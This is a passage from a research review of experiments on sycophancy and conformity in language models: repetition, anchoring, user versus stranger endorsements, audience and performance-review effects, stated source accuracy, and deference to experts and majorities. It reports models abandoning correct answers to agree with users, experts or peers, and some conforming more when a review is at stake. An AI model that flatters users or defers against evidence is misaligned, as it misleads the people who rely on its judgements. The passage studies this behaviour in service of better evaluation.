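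Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also prompting it to consider credibility. When the model chose between a government table and a repeated table with no source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. Reducing the effect of repetition this much while keeping most of the preference for credible sources would be surprising if a single process produced both.

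These models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. A person with a moment to think would probably notice that two tables were identical, and a reasoning model might too.

### The same number from a random generator and a reference book

Researchers can also keep a number in the prompt the same while changing its value as evidence. People's estimates tend to move toward an arbitrary number they saw before the question, an effect called anchoring. A model that copies should move toward a number wherever it came from, whereas a model that weighs evidence should ignore a number identified as random.

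Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with 50 factual questions about quantities. Each question came with a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt described that number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. Jhang measured the pull as follows:

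index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers. If the true value is 100, the two numbers are 150 and about 67, and an index of 0.43 corresponds to estimates of roughly 119 and 84.

GPT-6.1 Sol had an index of −0.03 for random numbers and 0.43 for numbers from the reliable source. The indices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 0.02 and 0.49. Gemini 3.8 Flash had indices of 0.04 and 0.22 with little reasoning, but it ignored both kinds of number with more reasoning. The results for two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, were too noisy to interpret.

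This is strong evidence against simple copying in the first two models, since the same digits had almost no effect under one label and a large effect under the other. Hu and Qu, by contrast, found 52.0% for the "random string" label. Newer models may be better at discounting worthless text, or numerical estimates may work differently from multiple-choice answers.

A model's prior knowledge also matters. In a pilot run, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 80% of the questions correctly without help, and there is little reason for a model to change an estimate that is already correct. Prior knowledge can't fully explain why random numbers had almost no effect, though, because the reliable label shifted estimates on the same questions.

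*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's median index was exactly 0 for facts it knew. For invented quantities, which it couldn't have known, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so it roughly repeated the number it had been shown. The usual figure for people is about 0.49. The model may have copied the number because it had no competing answer, or it may have used the number as the only clue available. A model judging two similar essays may also have no firm answer of its own to set against the prompt.

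Jhang also tested an adviser's choice, which is closer to an endorsement. In 32 everyday decisions between two options, the prompt marked one option as the current arrangement, the preselected default or the choice of an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The prompt stated that the first two labels had been assigned at random. Moving the adviser's choice from one option to the other changed the models' judgements by 50 to 72 percentage points on average. Moving either of the randomly assigned labels changed them by less than 4 points, even in the small Qwen model.

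Merely mentioning an option was therefore not enough to make these models favour it. But unlike a default, an adviser's choice implies that the option is better, so the models could still have been repeating the adviser's verdict without considering what the adviser knew. A test with an adviser who had picked at random would show whether they were, because the prompt would contain the same verdict but the verdict would no longer be evidence that the option was better.

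## Does it matter who endorses and who is watching?

Suppose two people favour the same answer and are equally likely to be right. If a model is sycophantic, its verdict should depend on which of them is the user and whether that person will see it. If it treats their opinions as evidence, they should count equally, and an audience should make no difference because it reveals nothing about the answers. Copying shouldn't depend on the audience either.

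An audience effect would support the view that models try to please, but the lack of one would count only against the version in which they adjust to whoever can reward them. Training may have made agreement a habit, and models may then keep agreeing whoever is watching, much as someone who has flattered people all their life may carry on when there is nothing to gain.

### A stranger's opinion and the user's

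*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses three prompts to separate the user's influence on a model's probability estimates from that of other people. The neutral prompt gives a piece of evidence and asks how likely an outcome is. The third-party prompt says that a named person, such as Emma, believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence. In the user prompt, "I believe" replaces "Emma believes".

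The January 2026 version of the study used three tasks:

- In conversation forecasting, the model read part of a conversation and estimated how it would end, for instance whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors would lead to a personal attack. The evidence was an invented development that made this more likely.
- In moral judgement, it estimated the probability that an action was moral. If a woman skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, the evidence might be that she supports three children and can't take more time off work.
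- In cultural judgement, it estimated whether an action was socially acceptable, and the evidence was the country where it took place.

A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks. Two annotators checked a sample and rated about 77% of the conversation evidence and 92% of the moral judgement evidence as good.

The study measures each shift as a change in log-odds. For the step from a stranger's opinion to the user's, the formula is:

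shift = ln[p_user / (1 − p_user)] − ln[p_stranger / (1 − p_stranger)]

A shift of 0.4 would raise a probability of 50% to about 60%. The table gives the average shifts when the models stated each probability once, with no randomness.

| Model | From neutral prompt to stranger's opinion | From stranger's opinion to user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
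| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An endorsement from the user moved all six models further than one from a stranger. The difference was statistically significant in each model, but its size varied widely. Replacing the stranger with the user would raise a 50% probability to 76% for the smallest Llama model, but only to about 52% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers instead sampled five answers per question, the user's extra influence was still small for those two models, at 0.08 and 0.12.

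The two Llama models best fit the explanation that models follow endorsements to please the user, since the user's opinion moved them a lot and a stranger's hardly moved them. GPT-4o-mini did nearly the opposite, with most of its shift coming from the stranger's opinion.

The stranger's effect is hard to measure with these prompts because the neutral one presents the evidence as a known fact, while the other two present it as somebody's reason for a belief. Framing it as a reason could make the evidence seem less certain or draw attention to its link with the outcome. Comparing the stranger and user prompts avoids this problem but changes the grammatical person, which *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) treats as a possible influence of its own.

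### How an opinion can reduce a model's error

The study also checks whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other. The model states how likely the outcome X is before it sees the evidence E, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that the model should reach after seeing E:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

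Suppose the model first assigns X a 40% probability, and assigns E a 60% probability if X is true and a 20% probability if X is false. After seeing E, its probability for X should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or about 67%. This standard doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for moral questions too.

The models did poorly by their own standard even when they were given no one's opinion. Their root-mean-square error ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion raised this error by 5.9 points for Llama 1B and 3.7 for Llama 3B. The changes for the other four models, between −3.2 and +1.6 points, were not statistically significant.

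These averages combine two opposite effects. If the model in the example says 55% when it should say 67%, it has updated too little, and a user's opinion that pushes it to 63% reduces its error from 12 points to 4. If it says 75%, it has updated too much, and a push to 81% increases its error from 8 points to 14. When the models had updated too little, the user's opinion cut the error by 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 35.5 for Mistral. When they had updated too much, it raised the error by 9.7 and 8.1 points respectively. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, because the opinion happened to compensate for a separate mistake.

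This pattern follows mostly from arithmetic, because the split covers only cases in which the user's opinion raised the probability estimate. Raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error, while raising one that is too low reduces the error unless it overshoots badly. The result is still a useful warning that a fall in error doesn't show that a model has reasoned better.

A more serious problem is that the Bayesian estimate leaves out the opinion itself. If the user is right 60% of the time and formed the opinion independently, the model in the example should go from 67% to 75%. BASIL would count those 8 points as error. But the user in these prompts bases the belief on evidence the model already has, so the opinion may add nothing new. We can't tell from the prompt whether the user knows anything else, so we can't use the error to measure how much of the shift was an attempt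 to please.

The researchers also corrected the models' initial estimates using known outcomes, but this reduced inconsistency only when they rescaled the later estimates to match. The correction could hardly affect the measured shifts, because the rescaling multiplies the odds under all three prompts by the same factor, which cancels out in the subtraction.

### Training a model to be consistent

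Atwell and colleagues then tried to train the extra deference out of Llama 3.2 1B. Their first method, BayesSFT, used supervised fine-tuning. From each task, they took the 200 neutral-prompt estimates that best matched the model's own Bayesian answer, and trained the model to give those estimates under all three prompts. BayesDPO adapts direct preference optimisation by rewarding whichever of two candidate estimates is closer to the Bayesian answer, instead of the one people prefer.

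Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error. The table shows what happened to the shifts.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Stranger, one answer | User's extra, one answer | Stranger, five answers | User's extra, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

BayesSFT removed most of the user's extra influence, but it also made the model follow strangers much more. With five answers per question, the total shift from the neutral prompt to the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced this total shift under both methods of asking. Training used the same target estimate for all three prompts, so a model that matched its targets exactly would show no shift between them.

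BayesSFT was a clear success if the only measure is the difference between the user and a stranger, but deference to strangers also grew. That growth might matter more for a model judge that reads about what most people prefer. These results come from one very small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

### Secret ballots and performance reviews

Bito and colleagues kept the endorsers' opinion the same and changed who would see the vote. They told the model that it belonged to a 20-person group choosing between a banana and an apple to display in a room, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the people it had asked informally all preferred the other. Following its peers therefore meant giving up its assigned preference.

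The prompts in the ballot test differed only in one sentence, which said either that the group would see each member's name and vote or that the ballot was secret. Further tests kept the ballot public and varied whether the vote would count in a performance review and whether the peers were regular colleagues or strangers the model would never work with again. A separate comparison varied whether the peers were said to have inspected the room's wall colour and lighting. The researchers ran each prompt 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one fruit.

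The table shows which conditions made each model follow its peers more often.

| Model | Public ballot | Performance review | Continuing relationship | Peers had seen the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Yes | No, already at 100% | Yes |
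| Llama-3.1-8B | No | No | No | No |

Neither a named ballot nor a performance review is evidence of which fruit looks better, so the evidence account doesn't predict these effects. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but followed its peers much more often when its vote would affect its review. A person who didn't mind being seen to disagree, but did mind getting a worse review for it, would behave the same way.

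The relationship test is less clear because the regular colleagues were people the model had "worked with before", while the others were meeting it for the first time. A person might reasonably trust the taste of familiar colleagues more, whether or not they expected to see them again. The review test also compares explicitly saying that the vote will count with explicitly saying that it won't. The second statement could cause part of the difference by making disagreement seem safer.

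The 120 runs also provide less evidence than 120 independent answers would. Five of the six models ran with randomness off or nearly off, so most runs would have repeated the same answer. The models also voted only on fruit, so the runs provide little evidence about how they would vote on anything else.

Peers who had seen the room had more influence, as the evidence account predicts. For the four models that also responded to the named ballot, neither explanation is enough by itself.

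### Popular speakers and green shirts

Bito and colleagues next tested whether models follow an endorser more often when others have agreed with that endorser before. The prompt included records of two past meetings. In both, a member called agent_57 spoke first, several others agreed, and the group adopted the proposal, by 15 votes to 4 and by 16 to 3. In the current meeting, either agent_57 or someone absent from the records stated a preference for a fruit. Four of the six models followed agent_57 more often than the other speaker, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B did not.

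The models may have favoured a colleague for being popular. But the records are also some evidence, because people whose proposals keep winning may have good judgement, or at least know what the group likes. When the decision is about taste, the right answer depends largely on what the group likes.

In the last behavioural test, agent_57 wore a green shirt, and a different speaker, agent_38, then stated a preference while wearing either green or yellow. Three models followed agent_38 more often in green, one followed more often in yellow, and two never followed. The researchers suggest that status might spread through an irrelevant attribute, as it can among people. Three models against one is weak support for this. The prompt also described a supporter of agent_57 as wearing green, so a model could have taken green as a sign of belonging to a faction. If the effect also appeared with more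 colours and topics, the evidence account would have difficulty explaining it, because the colour of a speaker's shirt is not evidence about fruit.

### Looking for two kinds of conformity inside a model

If following peers for approval differs from following them for information, the difference might be visible in a model's internal activity. Bito and colleagues looked for it in Llama-3.1-70B. A model of this kind processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or vector. At each layer l, they subtracted the vector for the prompt without a condition from the vector for the prompt with it:

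Δh_l = h_l(with) − h_l(without)

They did this for the named ballot and for the peers who had seen the room, then compared the two resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

The similarity between the two kinds of difference was below zero up to about layer 25. In later layers, each kind settled into a stable direction, and the two rapidly became more alike in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues attribute that final rise to the process of producing an output, which both kinds of conformity share, and suggest that the model represents the two differently in its early layers.

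The early difference could simply reflect the subjects the prompts mention. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting, so the model would represent the two changes differently even if neither affected its vote. A useful control would compare several sentences about publicity with several about peers' knowledge, and include some that leave the vote unchanged. The evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of influence would be stronger if the directions grouped by kind across different wordings and topics, and stronger still if adding one of these directions to the model's activity changed how it votes.

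### Whether a stranger's opinion is a hint about the user's

Comparing a model's shift toward a stranger's opinion with its shift toward the user's isolates sycophancy only if the stranger's opinion isn't itself a clue to what the user wants. Atwell and colleagues use the third-party prompt as a control for information, but they also expected it to produce some sycophancy, because mentioning only one side may suggest that the user leans that way. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 toward the stranger's opinion and by a further 0.08 when the opinion was the user's. Subtracting the 0.32 is fair if it was a response to information, but if it reflected a guess about the user, the remaining 0.08 understates the sycophancy.

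One way to test this is to have the user state their own view, so that the model doesn't have to guess it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran a similar test on two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took factual questions that the models could answer correctly and had the user favour one wrong option while an outside source, such as a university professor, favoured another. They also swapped the two options between the user and the source. When the models abandoned the right answer, they chose the more credible source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a wide margin.

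The professor's claim can't have been a hint about the user's opinion here, because the user had just stated a different one. This counts against the idea that models follow other people only to please the user. It doesn't show how models respond to an anonymous majority or an uninformed stranger, whose opinion might have little influence on its own.

In the same study, when nobody in the prompt had special knowledge, the models still followed an unsupported claim more often if it came from the user than from a neutral third party. That could reflect some remaining tendency to please the user, but the third-party wording may also play a part. A user who writes that a friend "thought the answer was" B passes the claim on without saying they agree, and a reader might take that as a sign of doubt.

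### Whether the model is playing a part

The fruit vote has a different weakness. Its prompt gives the model a name, colleagues and a private preference, then asks for a vote. A model that had learned how people behave in meetings could write a plausible vote for this character even if it had no tendency to seek approval itself. Deutsch and Gerard found that people yield more when others can identify them, and much fiction and office correspondence must show the same pattern.

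On this reading, GPT-5.1's response to the performance review shows that the model has learned that employees worry about reviews. A model's role can matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate, and found that personal information about the user affected a model's independence differently depending on the model's role.

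For someone building a team of AI agents, it may not matter much whether the agents are acting a part or seeking approval. If their prompts describe colleagues and reviews, they may suppress their disagreements either way. The distinction matters more for a model judge comparing two essays, whose prompt normally doesn't mention colleagues or a career. The fruit vote gives little reason to expect that judge to follow a majority in order to fit in.

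A simple check would be to give a model the same scenario about somebody else and ask how that person will vote. If publicity and reviews changed its predictions in the same way as its own votes, knowledge of human behaviour would be enough to explain the results. This match would not prove that the models were only acting, since a person who conforms can also predict that others will.

### When the user can't see the answer

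Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the effect of the audience without using a fictional meeting. The same four models answered factual questions, some of which came with a user's claim that a wrong option was right. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find it out. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

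The user's claim moved the models toward the wrong option about equally in both conditions. This is the opposite of the fruit result, and it comes from newer models on a task much closer to evaluation.

This null result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about who was watching. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. Alongside some of the factual questions, they also had the model choose between two actions, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. In other versions SAFE was always better, to catch models that picked RELAY whenever the user was watching. The researchers report that these checks confirmed that the models understood the audience and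 used that information when it mattered.

So these models probably don't follow a user's false claim deliberately, to win that user's approval. The result also fits a habit of agreeing that the models learned in training and show whoever is watching. The instructions may have weakened the test, because they ruled out any reward for approval even when the user could see the answer. In the fruit experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.1 reacted to the audience mainly when consequences were attached. A version in which the user's rating counted toward the score would show whether Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's models do the same.

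### What a test on real evaluations would need

Experiments on multiple-choice facts or fruit can't settle how model judges behave. A better experiment would use pairs of real answers for which researchers already know which is better, and would start from the judge's own verdict rather than from a preference assigned in the prompt. It would separately vary who endorses an answer (the user, a stranger or a majority) and who will read the verdict (the endorser, an unrelated person or nobody).

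The endorsers would need the same stated record, such as being right on 60% of similar pairs. Otherwise a judge might follow the user more because it treats the user as knowledgeable about the subject. Some prompts should also state the user's view, so that a stranger's opinion can't serve as a hint about that view.

Announcing an audience could change verdicts even when nobody has endorsed anything, perhaps by making the judge more cautious. The experimenter would therefore measure the endorsement's effect separately under each audience, then subtract:

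audience effect = (endorsed − not endorsed, when the endorser will see) − (endorsed − not endorsed, when nobody will see)

If an endorsement raises the judge's probability for an answer by 12 points when the endorser will read the verdict and by 9 points when nobody will, the audience accounts for 3 points. Detecting an effect that small would take many different pairs, and it would be easier to detect in the judge's probabilities than in its verdicts. The remaining 9 points could come from evidence, copying or a habit of agreeing.

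Researchers could look for the habit by also running the experiment on the model's base version. If the assistant gave the user's endorsement more weight than an equally reliable stranger's and the base version did not, that would be good evidence that training had taught the model to agree with users, even if the audience made no difference.

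## Does the shift match the endorser's reliability?

The evidence account predicts that a model will follow a source more if it is usually right than if it is usually wrong, while the copying account predicts no difference. The sycophancy account, which holds that models were trained to please, makes no clear prediction, since a stranger's track record reveals little about what the user hopes to hear. Researchers can test these predictions by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt, which also lets them calculate how much the endorsement should change the model's evaluation.

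### What a stated accuracy is worth

Take a question with ten options and a source that is right with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks each of the nine wrong options equally often. Suppose it names option X. The probability of that is r if X is right, and (1 − r)/9 if some rival option Y is right. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice therefore multiplies the odds of X against any one rival by:

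r ÷ [(1 − r)/9] = 9r / (1 − r)

An endorsement multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 81 if the source is right 90% of the time, by 9 if it is right 50% of the time, and by 2.25 if it is right 20% of the time. Even the 20% source deserves some weight, because a random pick would be right only 10% of the time.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of its own answer and spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the nine other answers, including X. Its own answer is 13.5 times as likely as X. If the 90% source names X, X should become 6 times as likely as the model's own answer, and the model should switch. If the 20% source names X, the model's own answer should still be 6 times as likely as X.

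Real sources don't spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives a more general formula, in which the multiplier is r/(1 − r) divided by the probability that a mistaken source would pick X. If X attracts half of all errors, the 90% source multiplies its odds by 18, and the 20% source halves them. With only four options, a source that is right 20% of the time does worse than chance, so if its errors are evenly spread, its choice of X counts slightly against X.

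Under all these changes, the 90% source should still multiply the odds by 36 times as much as the 20% source, as long as both make the same kinds of mistakes. A model that responds to both in the same way either isn't using the stated accuracy or already assigns its answers such high probability that neither source could change them.

### An audit with one fixed wrong option

The audit *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, by Ravikiran and Vohra, included this comparison. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu) from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and IndicMMLU-Pro. Four models answered every question under 11 prompts, giving 220,000 outputs. For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option at random and used it in all seven misleading prompts, so no source could seem more persuasive just because its wrong answer was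 more tempting.

A switch counted only when a model had answered correctly without a cue and then chose the cued wrong option. This restriction matters because, across four of the cues, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21.4% of its answers, but in only 10.1% of the cases where it had started with the right one.

The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that switched.

| Cue for the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
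|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant chose it | 1.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| A student guessed it | 5.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 34.7 |
| Most people chose it | 12.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| A subject expert chose it | 37.0 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Source right 20% of the time | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| Source right 50% of the time | 2.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 28.2 |
| Source right 90% of the time | 20.3 | 58.6 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

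Across all four models, the expert cue changed 41.1% of initially correct answers and the majority cue changed 12.5%. That ordering is sensible for hard exam questions, where most people may share a misconception that an expert would avoid. An endorsement's effect also depends on what is endorsed and how. Moon and colleagues found that a comment crediting a program to an expert developer barely changed their judges' evaluations, but that comment only named the program's author, without endorsing a particular answer as the expert cue does here.

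Following the expert lowered accuracy here only because the expert was always wrong. When the expert chose the right option, accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 49.9% when the added sentence named no answer. At these rates, deferring to experts would raise overall accuracy if they were right more than about 36% of the time. For majorities, the threshold is about 18%. These estimates are rough because real experts would not choose their wrong answers at random.

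The models differ more clearly in the rows with stated accuracies. Gemma went from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated accuracy rose, which rules out plain copying because all three prompts contain the same assertion. Claude also responded to the stated accuracy, but only when it was 90%. A model that weighs evidence could produce that pattern if, when it was right, its odds for the right answer were rarely below 9 to 1.

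GPT-5.4's line is low and almost flat, but we can't tell why, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not record how probable each option was before the cue. GPT-5.4 may have given its right answers such high probabilities that even a 90% source should not have overturned them. However, the expert cue changed 17.0% of those answers, so some could be moved, and the stated percentage may simply have had little effect.

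Qwen's line is also flat, but it is high, which is much harder to reconcile with learning from evidence. If a 20% source rightly overturned 27% of Qwen's answers, those answers must have led the endorsed ones by less than about 2 to 1. A 90% source should then have overturned all of those and many with larger leads. It overturned no more than the 20% source did, so the percentage seems to have had no effect on Qwen. The type of source did have some effect, since Qwen followed experts about twice as often as it followed other AI assistants. But it followed a student's guess nearly as often as an expert's choice.

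The audit has several limits, most of which its authors point out. The models answered with a single letter and had reasoning switched off, so they had little chance to consider what "correct 20% of the time" implies. Each source cue had only one wording, and the cues differed in more than the source they named. Claude gave no valid answer to 11.0% of the prompts with source cues, which the switch rates exclude.

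The researchers also didn't report a noise floor, meaning how often the irrelevant sentence alone made a model switch to the same wrong option. Claude's 2% could well be noise. GPT-5.4's 7% probably isn't all noise, since the target was one wrong option among as many as nine. If random switches were divided evenly among nine wrong options, 63% of its answers would have had to change for 7% to switch to the target.

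### When the prompt says how the source errs

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed two of these uncertainties. Their models reasoned before answering, and the prompt described a predictor that is right with a stated probability r and "otherwise chooses uniformly among the three incorrect options". With four options, the predictor's choice should multiply the odds that the chosen option is correct by 3r/(1 − r). They sampled at least 200 answers per question and prompt to measure the actual change in log-odds. This took so much compute that they could test only very small models.

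| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Both models moved toward the predictor's choice even when the prompt said the predictor was never right, which rules that choice out. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Qwen's shift at 95% was almost exactly the right size, but apparently by luck, since its shift was large at every stated accuracy.

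The models could move away from an option when told to. If a professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. They failed only when they had to infer from the endorser's low accuracy that they should move away. Their shift looks like mostly a fixed move toward any suggested answer, with a small adjustment for the endorser's reliability.

Guo and colleagues showed how training could create such a pull. They taught a tiny model to answer artificial four-option questions with hints from two sources, one right about 47.5% of the time and the other uninformative. After this stage, the model gave each source roughly the weight it deserved. They then rewarded it equally for choosing either source's suggested answer. It began to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. A model can therefore distinguish good sources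 from bad ones and still agree too much with both. The experiment doesn't establish that real assistants got their habits this way, because the researchers had no access to those models' training stages.

Larger and newer models may behave better. Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost entirely ignored numbers that the prompt described as random, although no adviser had chosen those numbers as answers.

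### Opposing and supporting advice

Advice can also support a model's first answer, and a model that weighs evidence should apply the same rule to supporting and opposing advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then showed it the answer of an invented second language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions, they hid the model's own first answer from it.

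Gemma switched answers more often when the opposing adviser was more accurate, as the evidence account predicts, but it switched too easily. A switch is justified only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence, so an adviser with 50% accuracy should never cause one. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed, unless its confidence had been above 77%. That threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy.

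The researchers also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. With the first answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, but a drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 37% and make the model switch answers. If the adviser agreed, confidence should rise to 90%, and a ratio of 1.095 would take it to 91%.

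Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence against a simple sycophancy explanation, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement and disagreement alike. Part of the asymmetry comes from measuring in probabilities, since a probability of 80% has less room to rise than to fall. In the example, equal shifts in log-odds would produce ratios of about 2.6 for opposing advice and 1.6 for supporting advice. The observed ratio for supporting advice is only 1.1, so some of the asymmetry remains unexplained.

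One possible explanation is that a suggested answer makes models give less weight to their own initial preferences. Kawada and Kellis found this in nine models doing arithmetic, with weights between 0.20 and 0.65 where the correct weight is 1. At a weight of 0.5, an initial lead of 81 to 1 shrinks to 9 to 1 before the suggestion adds any support for its own answer. This discount would add to the effect of opposing advice and cancel some of the effect of supporting advice. In the 80% example, a weight of 0.65 and a push of 1.45 in log-odds reproduce both ratios. However, this calculation covers only one case, and the discount may not be general, since Guo and colleagues estimated weights of 0.9 to 1.1 in small models that reasoned first.

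When Gemma received opposing advice, it switched answers 85.0% of the time if its own first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible, even though rereading that answer provides no new evidence. When the experiment attributed the visible answer to another model, seeing it no longer reduced switching. A model that merely repeated answers from the prompt should have stuck to the visible answer under either label.

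### Experts, friends and other models

Prompts outside the laboratory seldom include a source's accuracy, so a model has to judge reliability from who the source is. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared human experts, the user's friends and other language models as sources. Four models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. A prompt might add that the user had asked nine domain experts and all of them had answered no. The researchers made the unanimous answer right on a random half of the questions.

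When nine endorsers were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer in the following percentages of cases.

| Task | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Some of the agreement with endorsers would have happened anyway, because the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no endorsement. Endorsements from nine other models therefore added only about 5 percentage points, and endorsements from nine experts added about 25.

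In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answer, but when they did, they moved toward a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. When the person was a friend instead, they moved toward the friend in 28% to 40% of cases. So the models followed experts most often, and followed a friend somewhat less often than another language model.

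It is harder to establish whether the models trust experts too much. For Llama 3.3 70B, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds on reading questions by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. If the nine answered independently, these shifts would be correct for experts who are right 71% of the time, models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time. These levels of trust are modest, since the tested models themselves answered almost 90% of the questions correctly. The shift toward experts is excessive only if their errors tend to coincide or if the experts are less reliable than the label implies.

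Credible sources also influence models more than the user does. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad attributed the same false claim either to the user or to an expert or reference work, models changed their answers far more often for the expert or reference work.

### More endorsers and harder questions

A longer list of endorsers usually repeats the answer more often, so its greater influence could come from copying as well as from weighing evidence. Bajaj and Tiganj largely avoided this problem by stating the number of endorsers in one sentence, so the answer appeared once whether one expert or nine gave it. Larger groups still had more influence, which is better evidence that models weigh endorsements than the same result from a longer list would be. However, the kind of endorser mattered more than the number.

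*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) did use lists. It adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open models that can read images. In the main task, a model chose which of two coloured squares matched a third, after up to ten other participants had given the wrong answer. The researchers kept only images that the model always judged correctly on its own. Most models conformed more with each added participant, and some ended up giving the wrong answer almost every time. People's conformity usually stops rising once three or four others agree.

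Even a small share of correct answers in the list reduced conformity markedly, and an equal split almost eliminated it. Both copying and the evidence account predict the result for an equal split, because the two sides cancel out. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) placed a model among six others and varied how many of them agreed. Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number that agreed fell from six to three. But on another measure, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six dissented.

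Harder questions should also make a model defer more. When Bellina and colleagues made the colours gradually more alike, conformity rose, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B. Oddly, a model's confidence had no consistent effect. They conclude that difficulty drives conformity and that confidence doesn't protect against it, but their measure of confidence is weak. They used the raw score, or logit, for the correct option, whereas a model's probability for that option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. Adding 5 to both scores would make a model look more confident without changing its answer or its certainty. MUSE, which measured uncertainty by disagreement among repeated answers, found that models switched more often when they were unsure.

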